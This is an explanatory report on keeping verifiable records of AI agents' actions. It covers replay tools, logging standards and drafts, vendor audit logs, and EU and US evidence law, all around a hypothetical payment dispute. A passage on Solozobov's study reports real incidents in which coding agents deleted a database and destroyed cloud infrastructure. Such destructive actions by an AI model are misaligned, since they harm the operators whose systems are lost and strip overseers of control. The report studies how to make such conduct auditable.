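Boundary records can also help an investigator run the software again under the same conditions. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that does this for ordinary programs. It records the result of every system call and the exact moment of every interruption. On replay, rr supplies the recorded results instead of calling the kernel again, so the program repeats the same steps. Recording less than doubled the running time of programs that do little work in parallel.

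To replay an agent's run, software has to capture more. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) and Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, set out requirements that together cover:

- the code, settings and starting state
- every reply from the model
- every tool result and outside message
- the order of events
- any clock readings, random numbers and newly generated identifiers that the code uses

The model's replies are the hardest part to reproduce, because a rerun may give a different answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that this can happen even with a fixed random seed, and *NovaFabric* (2026) treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

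Replay systems get around this by saving the replies. Nakajima's software stores each one under a hash of the full request. During a replay, it recomputes the hash and returns the stored reply without contacting the model. In strict mode, it compares every new event with the original and stops at the first difference. This exposes, for example, code that reads the clock directly.

An investigator can also replay part of a run and let the rest execute normally, as *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) proposes. This could help with the clinic's dispute. Suppose the AI company's stored reply contains the supplier's correct account number. An auditor could connect the firm's March software to a simulated bank and feed the software that reply. If the software then requested a transfer to the fraudster's account, the error would lie in the software or the data it used, not in the model's reply.

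Recording for this kind of replay took 0.023 milliseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call to a model or tool. In six test incidents, including a payment to a substituted account, the method caught the faulty code and accepted the corrected version every time. But Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together.

Unrecorded inputs can mislead the auditor. If the March software looked up account numbers in a database and nobody recorded the results, a replay in April would use April's entries. It might reproduce the wrong payment only because someone had edited the database since March.

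A replay also cannot establish that the recorded inputs are genuine. *Proof of Execution* (2026) limits its guarantee to consistency with the recorded context. If the firm had changed the account number in its stored copy of the model's reply, the replay would produce a payment to the wrong account, and the model would appear to be at fault. The auditor would need a copy of that reply from the AI company or from a recorder that the firm could not alter.

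## How far have standards and deployed products come?

The clinic's auditor can replay the March run only if someone kept the right records in a form outsiders can read. The main standards for AI logs are still drafts, so each operator largely decides what to record.

### The international and European logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is the main international standard being prepared for AI logs. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had become a final draft by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. The standard covers the logging capabilities an AI system should have and a common model for the information in its logs.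 It assumes that the operator also has a risk management system.

The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) warns that the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. Smith explains that ISO supplies the technical content and the European document connects it to the EU's AI Act. Once finished, a standard of this kind can give companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

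According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as to its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as to its users or environment. It also covers how to choose which events to log, and sets special rules for remote biometric identification. The draft's table of contents shows the clauses on implementing, storing and protecting logs all starting on the same page, so the draft probably doesn't specify a cryptographic design in any detail. Many of the listed events concern risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a log built around them might not contain the account number in the clinic's dispute.

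Work on other parts of the AI Act has moved faster. In July 2026 the British standards body BSI published EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI systems, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*. The logging standard that goes with it is still a draft.

### SCITT, a finished standard for signed statements

In June 2026 the IETF published an architecture called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It applies the idea behind Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe the process:

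1. An issuer signs a statement about an item, such as a security test of a program.
2. A *transparency service* checks the statement's metadata against its registration policy and adds the statement to an append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement.
4. Anyone who relies on the statement later checks both the issuer's signature and the receipt.

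The service doesn't have to read the statement, which may be encrypted, and it can store just a hash of it. The bookkeeping firm could register a checkpoint of its log every evening without revealing its customers' business. The clinic would accept only checkpoints with a receipt from a service it trusted.

Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves that the issuer produced a statement, but the statement may be false. They also state that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and that readers can't assume the log's order matches the order in which the issuer made the statements unless the service promises this.

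The standard also doesn't define what a record of an agent's action should contain, and its examples all come from software supply chains. A companion document, *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), describes how different companies' software would connect to a transparency service, but it was still a draft in May 2026.

The standard's working group aimed to submit the architecture for publication in December 2023, but Birkholz and colleagues were still revising it in October 2025. The IETF's newer work on agents could also take years.

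### A working-group draft on agent identity

The most advanced IETF document on agents is AIMS, which describes how an agent should identify itself and obtain permission to act. It started as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by six people at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. WIMSE, an IETF working group on software identity, has since adopted the proposal, and a working-group draft had replaced it by September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it. AIMS explains how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new ones.

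Zhao quotes the draft's rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The rule applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, and it creates no legal duty. The draft requires at least seven fields in each record. According to the website API Evangelist, these include the agent's identifier, the person it acted for, the decision and a *correlation ID*, a shared label that lets a reader match entries about the same action in different systems. It could connect the clinic's approval, the model's reply and the bank's transfer.

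But Zhao found that the seven fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A record could meet the minimum by showing that the agent requested a transfer but not which account it named, which is the most important detail in the clinic's dispute. AIMS is more helpful on approvals, because it states that a confirmation in an agent's interface is not authorisation in itself and has to be tied to a permission from the authorisation server.

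### Individual drafts for agent records

Several people have submitted their own formats for agent records to the IETF as *individual drafts*. Some have "Standards Track" on the first page, but that label only describes what the author hopes the document will become. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and it has "no formal standing in the IETF standards process", according to the IETF's notice on one of them, *Securing service-to-service traffic by WIMSE Token* (Liu, Wang and Yi, 2024). Each draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. A supplier who claims to follow an individual draft may still keep good records, but the IETF may not have reviewed the format.

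Three of these drafts show how differently people think about what an agent's record should contain:

| | Agent Audit Trail | Governance Audit Record | Testimony Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version seen | 19 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
| Main subject | Each action | Decisions and permissions in a whole session | What the system believed, on what evidence, and what it did |
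| Who writes the record | The agent or a separate recorder | A component that enforces the rules | The system itself |
| Human approval | Optional field for human intervention | Events from a companion draft on human escalation | Required for high-risk actions from the third of four levels |
| Protection against edits | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Signatures, plus a SCITT log at the highest level | Hash of the listed entries at the highest level |

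*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires twelve fields in every record. They identify the agent, its version and the session, describe the action and its outcome, and link the record to the one before it. The identity of the language model is optional, so a compliant log might not show which model chose the action. To protect privacy, records contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text, so anyone who may need the text later also has to keep the originals.

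One required field states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because a log written afterwards can't show that a rule was enforced beforehand. For high-risk systems, the software must record the authorisation decision before any action that changes something outside the system. But the same software fills in the field, so it could falsely label a late record as an early one. An outside timestamp obtained before the payment would be better evidence, but Sharif makes that optional too.

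*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a component that decides what an agent may do and signs a record of each session. Neither the agent nor its users may suppress these records. How reliable the records are depends on where the component runs. At the first level it can be a library inside the application, at the second it is a separate process, and at the third it runs in attested hardware. A firm that controls a first-level component could change its code to falsify the records. Only the third level requires the operator to register session records with a SCITT service.

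Sato's format is also still changing. An August revision replaced the method for building Merkle trees because the previous one had a known type of weakness that could let different sets of records produce the same root. The format relies on nine companion drafts by Sato, which makes it harder for others to adopt.

*The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026) deals more with why a system acted. An entry can describe a belief, the evidence for it, a conflict between beliefs, a decision or an approval. In the clinic's case, one entry might give the supplier's old account number from the accounting system, and another the new number from the fraudulent email. From the second level upwards, a conflict entry must refer to both beliefs, and the record must keep both even if the agent later chose one. This would help an investigator, but only if the agent noticed and recorded the conflict.

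Clifford separates facts that a reader can check from the record alone, such as whether a hash matches the entries it covers, from facts that the reader has to take on trust, such as whether an approver's name came from a login system. He also examined five systems, built by other developers, that take or control actions. In four, approvals did not identify a person or a named role, and he couldn't establish whether they did in the fifth.

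*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) also proposes signed records to accompany AIMS, and another proposal, the Attested Inference Receipt, covers single answers from secure hardware. Until one format gains wide support, an auditor may need different software for each supplier's logs.

### What an operator can use today

Large software vendors already sell audit logs. In 2025, Microsoft's Purview service recorded who used the company's Copilot assistant, when, and which files the assistant consulted. It kept standard audit records for 180 days. These records did not include the text of prompts and answers, which Microsoft stored separately. If the bookkeeping firm used such a service, Microsoft's entries would be useful evidence in a dispute between the firm and the clinic, in which Microsoft has no stake, but weaker evidence in a dispute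 with Microsoft itself.

A vendor's log can also have gaps. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot could do so without leaving the usual audit entry for the file. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the fix would not restore entries that were already missing.

Providers may keep a copy of a model's replies for only a short time. In 2025, OpenAI stored responses from its main developer interface for 30 days by default, and customers could turn storage off. The clinic's supplier complained three weeks after the payment, so a 30-day limit would have left about nine days to request the copy. Stored copies may also be incomplete, as Dai and colleagues found with OpenAI.

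Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that keeps a tamper-evident log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. Operators can add it to an agent with one line of code, and anyone can check the chain without the vendor's permission. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values, but it finds secrets by looking for common patterns, so it could miss unusual ones.

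Zorz notes that such a chain proves integrity but not completeness, and that an outside witness should hold its checkpoints. The recorder also runs inside the agent, so someone who controls the agent's code could bypass it.

Kuan told Zorz that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package. He expects demand from insurers and from standards such as AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that he says requires tamper-evident logging. He has a commercial interest in that demand because he plans to earn money from a hosted witness service. But the audit of sixteen agent frameworks did show a need for outside records.

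### Proofs and receipts from large providers

As of early December 2026, no large provider is known to attach a cryptographic proof or a signed hardware receipt to its ordinary answers. OpenAI attaches a configuration fingerprint to some answers, but this is not a proof. Anthropic released FlashProve as a prototype for an open model, not as a feature of Claude. Apple's Private Cloud Compute protects the user's data but does not certify answers for other people.

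The bookkeeping firm could therefore buy a sandbox, an audit log or a server with secure hardware today, but not a proof of what a leading closed model output. Some of the most widely used tools produce the weakest evidence when the party that runs them is the one being checked.

| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Fact that supports the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree logs | In production on the web | Certificate Transparency logs record website certificates |
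| SCITT | Finished standard | The IETF published it in June 2026, though the companion interface was still a draft in May |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | StandICT.eu still listed it at this stage in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft open to change | CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | The WIMSE group had adopted it by September 2026 |
| Agent Audit Trail, Governance Audit Record, Testimony Record | Individual drafts | Each is one person's submission, without IETF endorsement |
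| Vendors' audit logs | In production | Microsoft logs the use of Copilot, but customers have to trust its records |
| Open-source hash-chained recorders | Early product | Most users of halo-record are still trying it out |
| Comparison with a second writer | Research prototype | Dai and colleagues tested it on short programming tasks |
| Full proofs of inference | Research prototypes | FlashProve checks one token by default, and Sable does not hide the weights |
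| Statistical checks of inference | Research method, usable with open models | Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B |
| Trusted execution environments | In production, with serious known attacks | Nvidia's GPUs support them, but researchers have forged Intel and AMD attestations |
| Signed receipts for single answers from secure hardware | Draft with a demonstration | Tsyrulnikov's company performs the full check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves |
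| Sandboxes | In production for restricting programs | Docker and Firecracker are available now, but Tracekit Box's signed records are new and lightly tested |
| Replay of agent runs | Research prototype | Chawla and Koul tested their method with simulated models |
| Receipts from the services an agent contacts | Proposal | Figuera put adoption by services at zero |

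## What do laws and courts ask of AI records?

Some laws require companies to keep records of an AI system, and separate rules decide whether a court will accept those records as evidence. The bookkeeping firm could offer its log to a judge even if it had no legal duty to record its agent's actions. A company can also keep every log the law requires, and a judge may still give those logs little weight.

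### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The main logging duties are in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and they apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that affects the safety of those products can also count as high-risk.

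Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, even if another company runs the model. In the table, "developer" means the Act's provider and "operator" means its deployer.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
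| Article 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Operator | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, mostly describes events by their purpose. The system must be able to record whatever helps people spot risks and substantial changes, follow the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum contents:

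- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change that period. The appliedAI Institute describes the same six-month minimum for operators. An operator whose logs are on someone else's servers may have none under its control to keep.

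None of these provisions requires tamper-evident logs, so a developer could comply with a plain text file that any administrator can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, but it doesn't mention logs, and an operator that edits its own log is not an outsider. The technical standards still in preparation may require more. Article 21 gives public authorities access to a developer's logs, but the Act gives no such access to the other side in a private dispute.

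The duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I products

According to Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council (2026) said they made it because standards and national authorities were late. They also allowed the Commission to limit the logging duties for some Annex I products if product law already gives equal protection.

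Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may never have to meet Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The 2026 regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The office can order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance, and can fine those that refuse. During an inspection, its officials may copy or seal records, which would protect the evidence from later edits.

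Paying a supplier is not an Annex III use, so the Act would probably not require the bookkeeping firm to log its agent's actions, even after 2027. Tax and accounting laws would require the firm to keep invoices and account books, but not the agent's prompts.

### When missing records count against a manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some companies a stronger reason to keep records. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date recently corrected from 9 December (Baird, 2026).

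Many countries are late. Baird counted three that had finished by September. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

The clinic could not recover its €18,400 under the Directive, which compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's policy of making customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable under the Directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it causes only financial loss.

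Suppose instead that the clinic uses AI software to calculate doses of a sedative, and a patient suffers an injury after receiving too much. She sues the software's manufacturer. She has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the manufacturer has most of the technical records. The Directive helps her in three steps:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
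2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

According to the text on Lexaris, the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend disclosure to documents that the manufacturer must create from existing evidence. A court could therefore ask for a readable timeline instead of raw logs.

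If disclosure fails or does not settle the matter, the court may have to presume what the patient cannot prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
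| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 48, a patient who pleads excessive difficulty doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

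Recital 46 links the Directive to the AI Act by extending the presumption about safety rules to products that lack legally required logging functions. Once Article 12 applies to the dosing software, a version that cannot record events could count as defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

These rules make good records more valuable to the manufacturer. Normally, a missing log hurts the person who has to prove the case, so the manufacturer may be better off without a log. Under the Directive, the manufacturer may need the log to rebut a presumption, for example by showing that the software recommended a safe dose and a nurse entered a different one.

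Records could also help to divide the blame between companies. If the patient sues the model's supplier as the maker of a defective component, the supplier can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. This resembles the dispute between the AI company and the bookkeeping firm, and a copy of the model's reply that neither side could have altered would be useful evidence in both disputes.

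But the incentive is incomplete, because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and one that never kept logs has none to withhold. If no law required a log, the patient would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult and still show that a defect is likely. Under the Directive, national law also determines whether she can obtain evidence from companies she hasn't sued.

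A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have extended some of this help to claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over the idea. For now, the clinic has to rely on its contract with the firm and on national court procedure.

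### Getting a log admitted in a US court

In a US federal court, the firm would first have to authenticate its log. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the firm claims it is. This is a low standard, because the judge only decides whether a reasonable jury could accept the log as genuine. The firm could call an engineer who knows the system, or describe the process that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results.

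Since December 2017, a firm has often been able to submit a written certificate instead of the engineer's testimony. For records generated by an electronic system, Rule 902(13) requires a qualified person to certify that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A specialist typically hashes the original and the copy and certifies that the hashes match. Under both rules, the firm must notify the other side before trial to give it a fair chance to object.

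A Rule 902(14) certificate based on matching hashes shows that a copy is identical to the file the specialist copied, but not that the file was unchanged before then. If the specialist copies the log in April, only an earlier hash, such as the clinic's checkpoint, could show that nobody had changed the log since March.

Courts have disagreed about how much to worry that someone may have edited an electronic record. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a federal judge in Washington admitted emails despite the defence's argument that someone could have altered them, but let the defence make that argument to the jury. In *In re Vinhnee* (2005), a bankruptcy appeals panel in California upheld the exclusion of American Express's account records because the company's witness could not explain how its computers kept the records from changing. American Express lost that part of its case even though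 the debtor never came to the trial. A company with an editable log might get it admitted under the first approach, but a tamper-evident log would be safer under both.

### Machines, people and hearsay

The firm's log must also satisfy the rule against *hearsay*. A party generally can't use a statement someone made outside the courtroom to prove that the statement is true, because the other side can't cross-examine that person. Under Rule 801, only a person can make such a statement, so courts have usually held that purely automatic output is not hearsay.

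In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth image showing where border agents had arrested a man was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates. The marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand.

An agent's log contains both automatic output, such as the time of a bank request, and people's statements, such as the supplier's email that "we have never changed banks." The clinic needs an exception to the hearsay rule if it offers that email to prove that the supplier kept the same bank. The rules generally allow a party to use statements by the other side's employees about their own work. The firm could therefore offer the confirmation under the manager's name against the clinic, but the firm would still have to show that the manager wrote it.

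The most important hearsay exception for company logs is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. It admits a record that someone with knowledge of an event made at or near the time it happened, if the business regularly makes and keeps such records. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

Courts are therefore more likely to admit records made as a matter of routine. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a train driver's account of a crash as a business record because the railway had prepared it mainly for use in litigation. A log that the firm's software writes for every payment has a better chance of being admitted than a summary an employee writes after the supplier complains.

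### Timestamps and ledgers under EU law

Under Article 41 of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is *qualified*, meaning that it comes from a provider that national authorities supervise, the court must also presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data it covers have not changed.

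Suppose the firm had sent the hash of its log to a qualified provider for a timestamp on the evening of the payment. If the April log still had that hash, the clinic would need evidence against the timestamp to argue that someone had changed the log since March. Without a qualified timestamp, the firm would need its own evidence to persuade the court that the log was unchanged.

A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers. Under Articles 45k and 45l, records in a qualified ledger are presumed to be intact and in the correct chronological order. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, which must also establish where each record came from and make any later change immediately detectable. A public blockchain such as Ethereum doesn't qualify because no such provider manages it. A court can still consider a hash that a firm published there, but the firm would have to explain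 why the hash is reliable.

eIDAS also gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. If the manager had signed an approval of the account number in this way, the clinic would find it much harder to disown than a line in the firm's log.

These presumptions do not cover whether an entry is true or the log is complete, and even a qualified timestamp cannot rule out a second version of the log.

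### Genuine records can be wrong

According to the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only authenticity. In the note's example, someone certifies a printout of a web page that contains a defamatory statement, but the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Similarly, the clinic could accept the firm's certificate as proof that the log came from the firm's system and still deny that the manager typed the confirmation.

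In the United Kingdom's Post Office scandal, courts relied too heavily on computer records that were genuine but unreliable. Between 1999 and 2015, they convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely.

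US judges test the reliability of expert witnesses under Rule 702. But Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that this rule does not clearly apply when a party offers opinion-like AI output without an expert, for example with a certificate under Rule 902(13). He adds that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

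In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. He would use hearsay law to close this gap.

The committee that Furman chairs proposed a separate rule, Rule 707, which was published in August 2025. It would have applied the tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" would literally cover any computer printout. Some commenters thought no problem existed yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that unexamined AI evidence was already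 reaching criminal trials.

In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and chose for further study a narrower draft that covers only the products of artificial intelligence. A party would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional cases. The party would also have to give notice.

In June the committee's parent body also held the rule back, according to Proskauer. LexVisio (2026) reported in August that the committee had scheduled a small conference with technical experts for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

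Even if Rule 707 survives, it would not apply to most log entries, because a record that the agent contacted the bank at 09:14 is not an expert opinion. The rule could apply if the firm had a language model read the log and offered the court the model's conclusion that nobody had tampered with it. Models often misjudged such records in tests by Dai and colleagues, and a judge ought to hear about those errors before the jury hears the conclusion.

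The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) to handle forgeries made with AI. A party who alleges such a forgery would first have to produce some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than Rule 901 sets. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that few cases have arisen so far. Under this rule, an approval with a signature and an early timestamp would be easier to defend than a voice recording of the manager.

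### When one law says keep and another says delete

Logs often contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep only as long as they need it. People can also ask a company to erase data about them. The AI Act does not override these rules, so a company can't cite Article 19 or 26 to justify keeping every prompt forever.

Under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, a company may refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Under Article 18, someone who needs data about themselves for a claim can ask a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. These exceptions cover data with a real connection to the obligation or claim, not a whole log that might be useful one day.

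A court order to preserve records can conflict with a duty to delete them, as happened in a copyright case in New York. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for answers that reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days after a user removed it, and the publishers feared that it was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order expressly included conversations that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase.

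OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

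US law also penalises a party that fails to preserve evidence. The duty to preserve begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if electronic information is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be replaced. But the court may tell a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The EU Directive does not require such intent for a court to presume a defect when a party fails to disclose evidence.

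The firm therefore needs to be able to suspend automatic deletion. A log still verifies after crypto-erasure has made its content unreadable, but that would not excuse the firm for destroying the keys after the supplier complained. From the day of the complaint, the firm should keep the prompts, replies and approvals connected with the €18,400 payment, while continuing to delete its other customers' data on schedule.

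## What does it mean to design an AI system for evidence?

After the supplier complained, the bookkeeping firm could preserve its existing records but could not create ones that nobody had made in March. *Evidentiary design* means deciding, before the system runs, which claims should be provable and which records would settle them. The term describes a way of working, not an established standard, and most of its parts come from older fields.

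### Working backwards from a dispute

In January, the clinic and the firm could have asked what they would argue about if a payment went wrong. One likely answer is whether the clinic had approved the account that received the money. Working backwards from that argument, they might have agreed on the following:

| Decision | What the clinic and the firm agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent paid only into accounts that the manager had approved beforehand |
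| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 2: an approval must name the supplier, the account number and the highest amount |
| Actions and period | Every payment from the clinic's bank account made with the agent's own login, 1–31 March |
| Records and writers | Payments, recorded by the bank; approvals, recorded by a separate approval service |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a payment has no earlier matching approval and the approval records are complete; supported if the bank's records are complete and every payment matches; otherwise undecidable |
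| Custody | The approval service sends both sides a signed copy of each approval on the same day |
| Access | Either side may give both sets of records to an auditor |
| Retention | Until the deadline for legal claims has passed, or longer if a dispute begins |

The table omits the firm's own log. The log could help explain why the agent chose an account, but neither side would need it to establish whether the manager had approved one.

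Many operators collect logs first and assume they can use them to answer whatever question comes up. Solozobov (2026) calls this the container fallacy in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*. For example, a gateway's log may show that the gateway allowed a command, but not what the command did to a database.

Solozobov examined the public accounts of three incidents. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database in July 2025, and a user of the coding tool Cursor reported a destructive command that August. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed cloud infrastructure belonging to DataTalks.Club, an online data community. All three accounts identified the agent and what it did, but none included the policy or permissions that allowed the action.

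Each account scored 57% for completeness on Solozobov's scale. That score is generous because the scale gives full credit for the agent's reasoning, which nobody could see. Without that credit, each would have scored 43%. Solozobov worked alone and classified the incidents with his own software. The companies may also hold better records than they published.

### Where the idea comes from

The closest precedent for designing an AI system for evidence is forensic readiness, a practice from computer security. In *Forensic Readiness*, Tan (2001) gave it the objectives of collecting as much credible evidence as possible and making investigations cheaper. In 2004 Robert Rowlingson turned the idea into a ten-step process for organisations, which starts with the business situations in which an organisation might need digital evidence before turning to the sources of that evidence.

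A more familiar example is the flight recorder, which aircraft carry on every flight so that investigators will have data if there is a crash. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry an equivalent to continuously record sensor data and internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard. It covers the robot's control decisions as well as its sensors and motors, and is meant to help investigate near misses as well as accidents.

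The researchers also rehearsed an investigation, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

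The clinic has a different aim, which is to find out who owes it €18,400. Unlike a flight recorder, which engineers build to survive a crash, the clinic's records have to withstand tampering by someone with a motive to change them.

Financial auditing deals with that kind of mistrust. In an *assurance engagement*, an independent practitioner checks someone's statement against agreed criteria. The international standard ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to ask, before accepting the work, whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows this structure for claims about AI agents but leaves out other parts of professional practice, such as sampling, the auditor's independence and rules on how large an error must be to matter.

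### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues, April 2026) sets out five dimensions of what an agent's records have to contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The last column applies these dimensions to the clinic's case.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to learn | A gap that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log contains the transfer but not the account number |
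| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | The log leaves out a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the policy | No record contains the amount the manager approved |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the program that contacted the bank, but not who gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the records are trustworthy | An administrator can edit the log |

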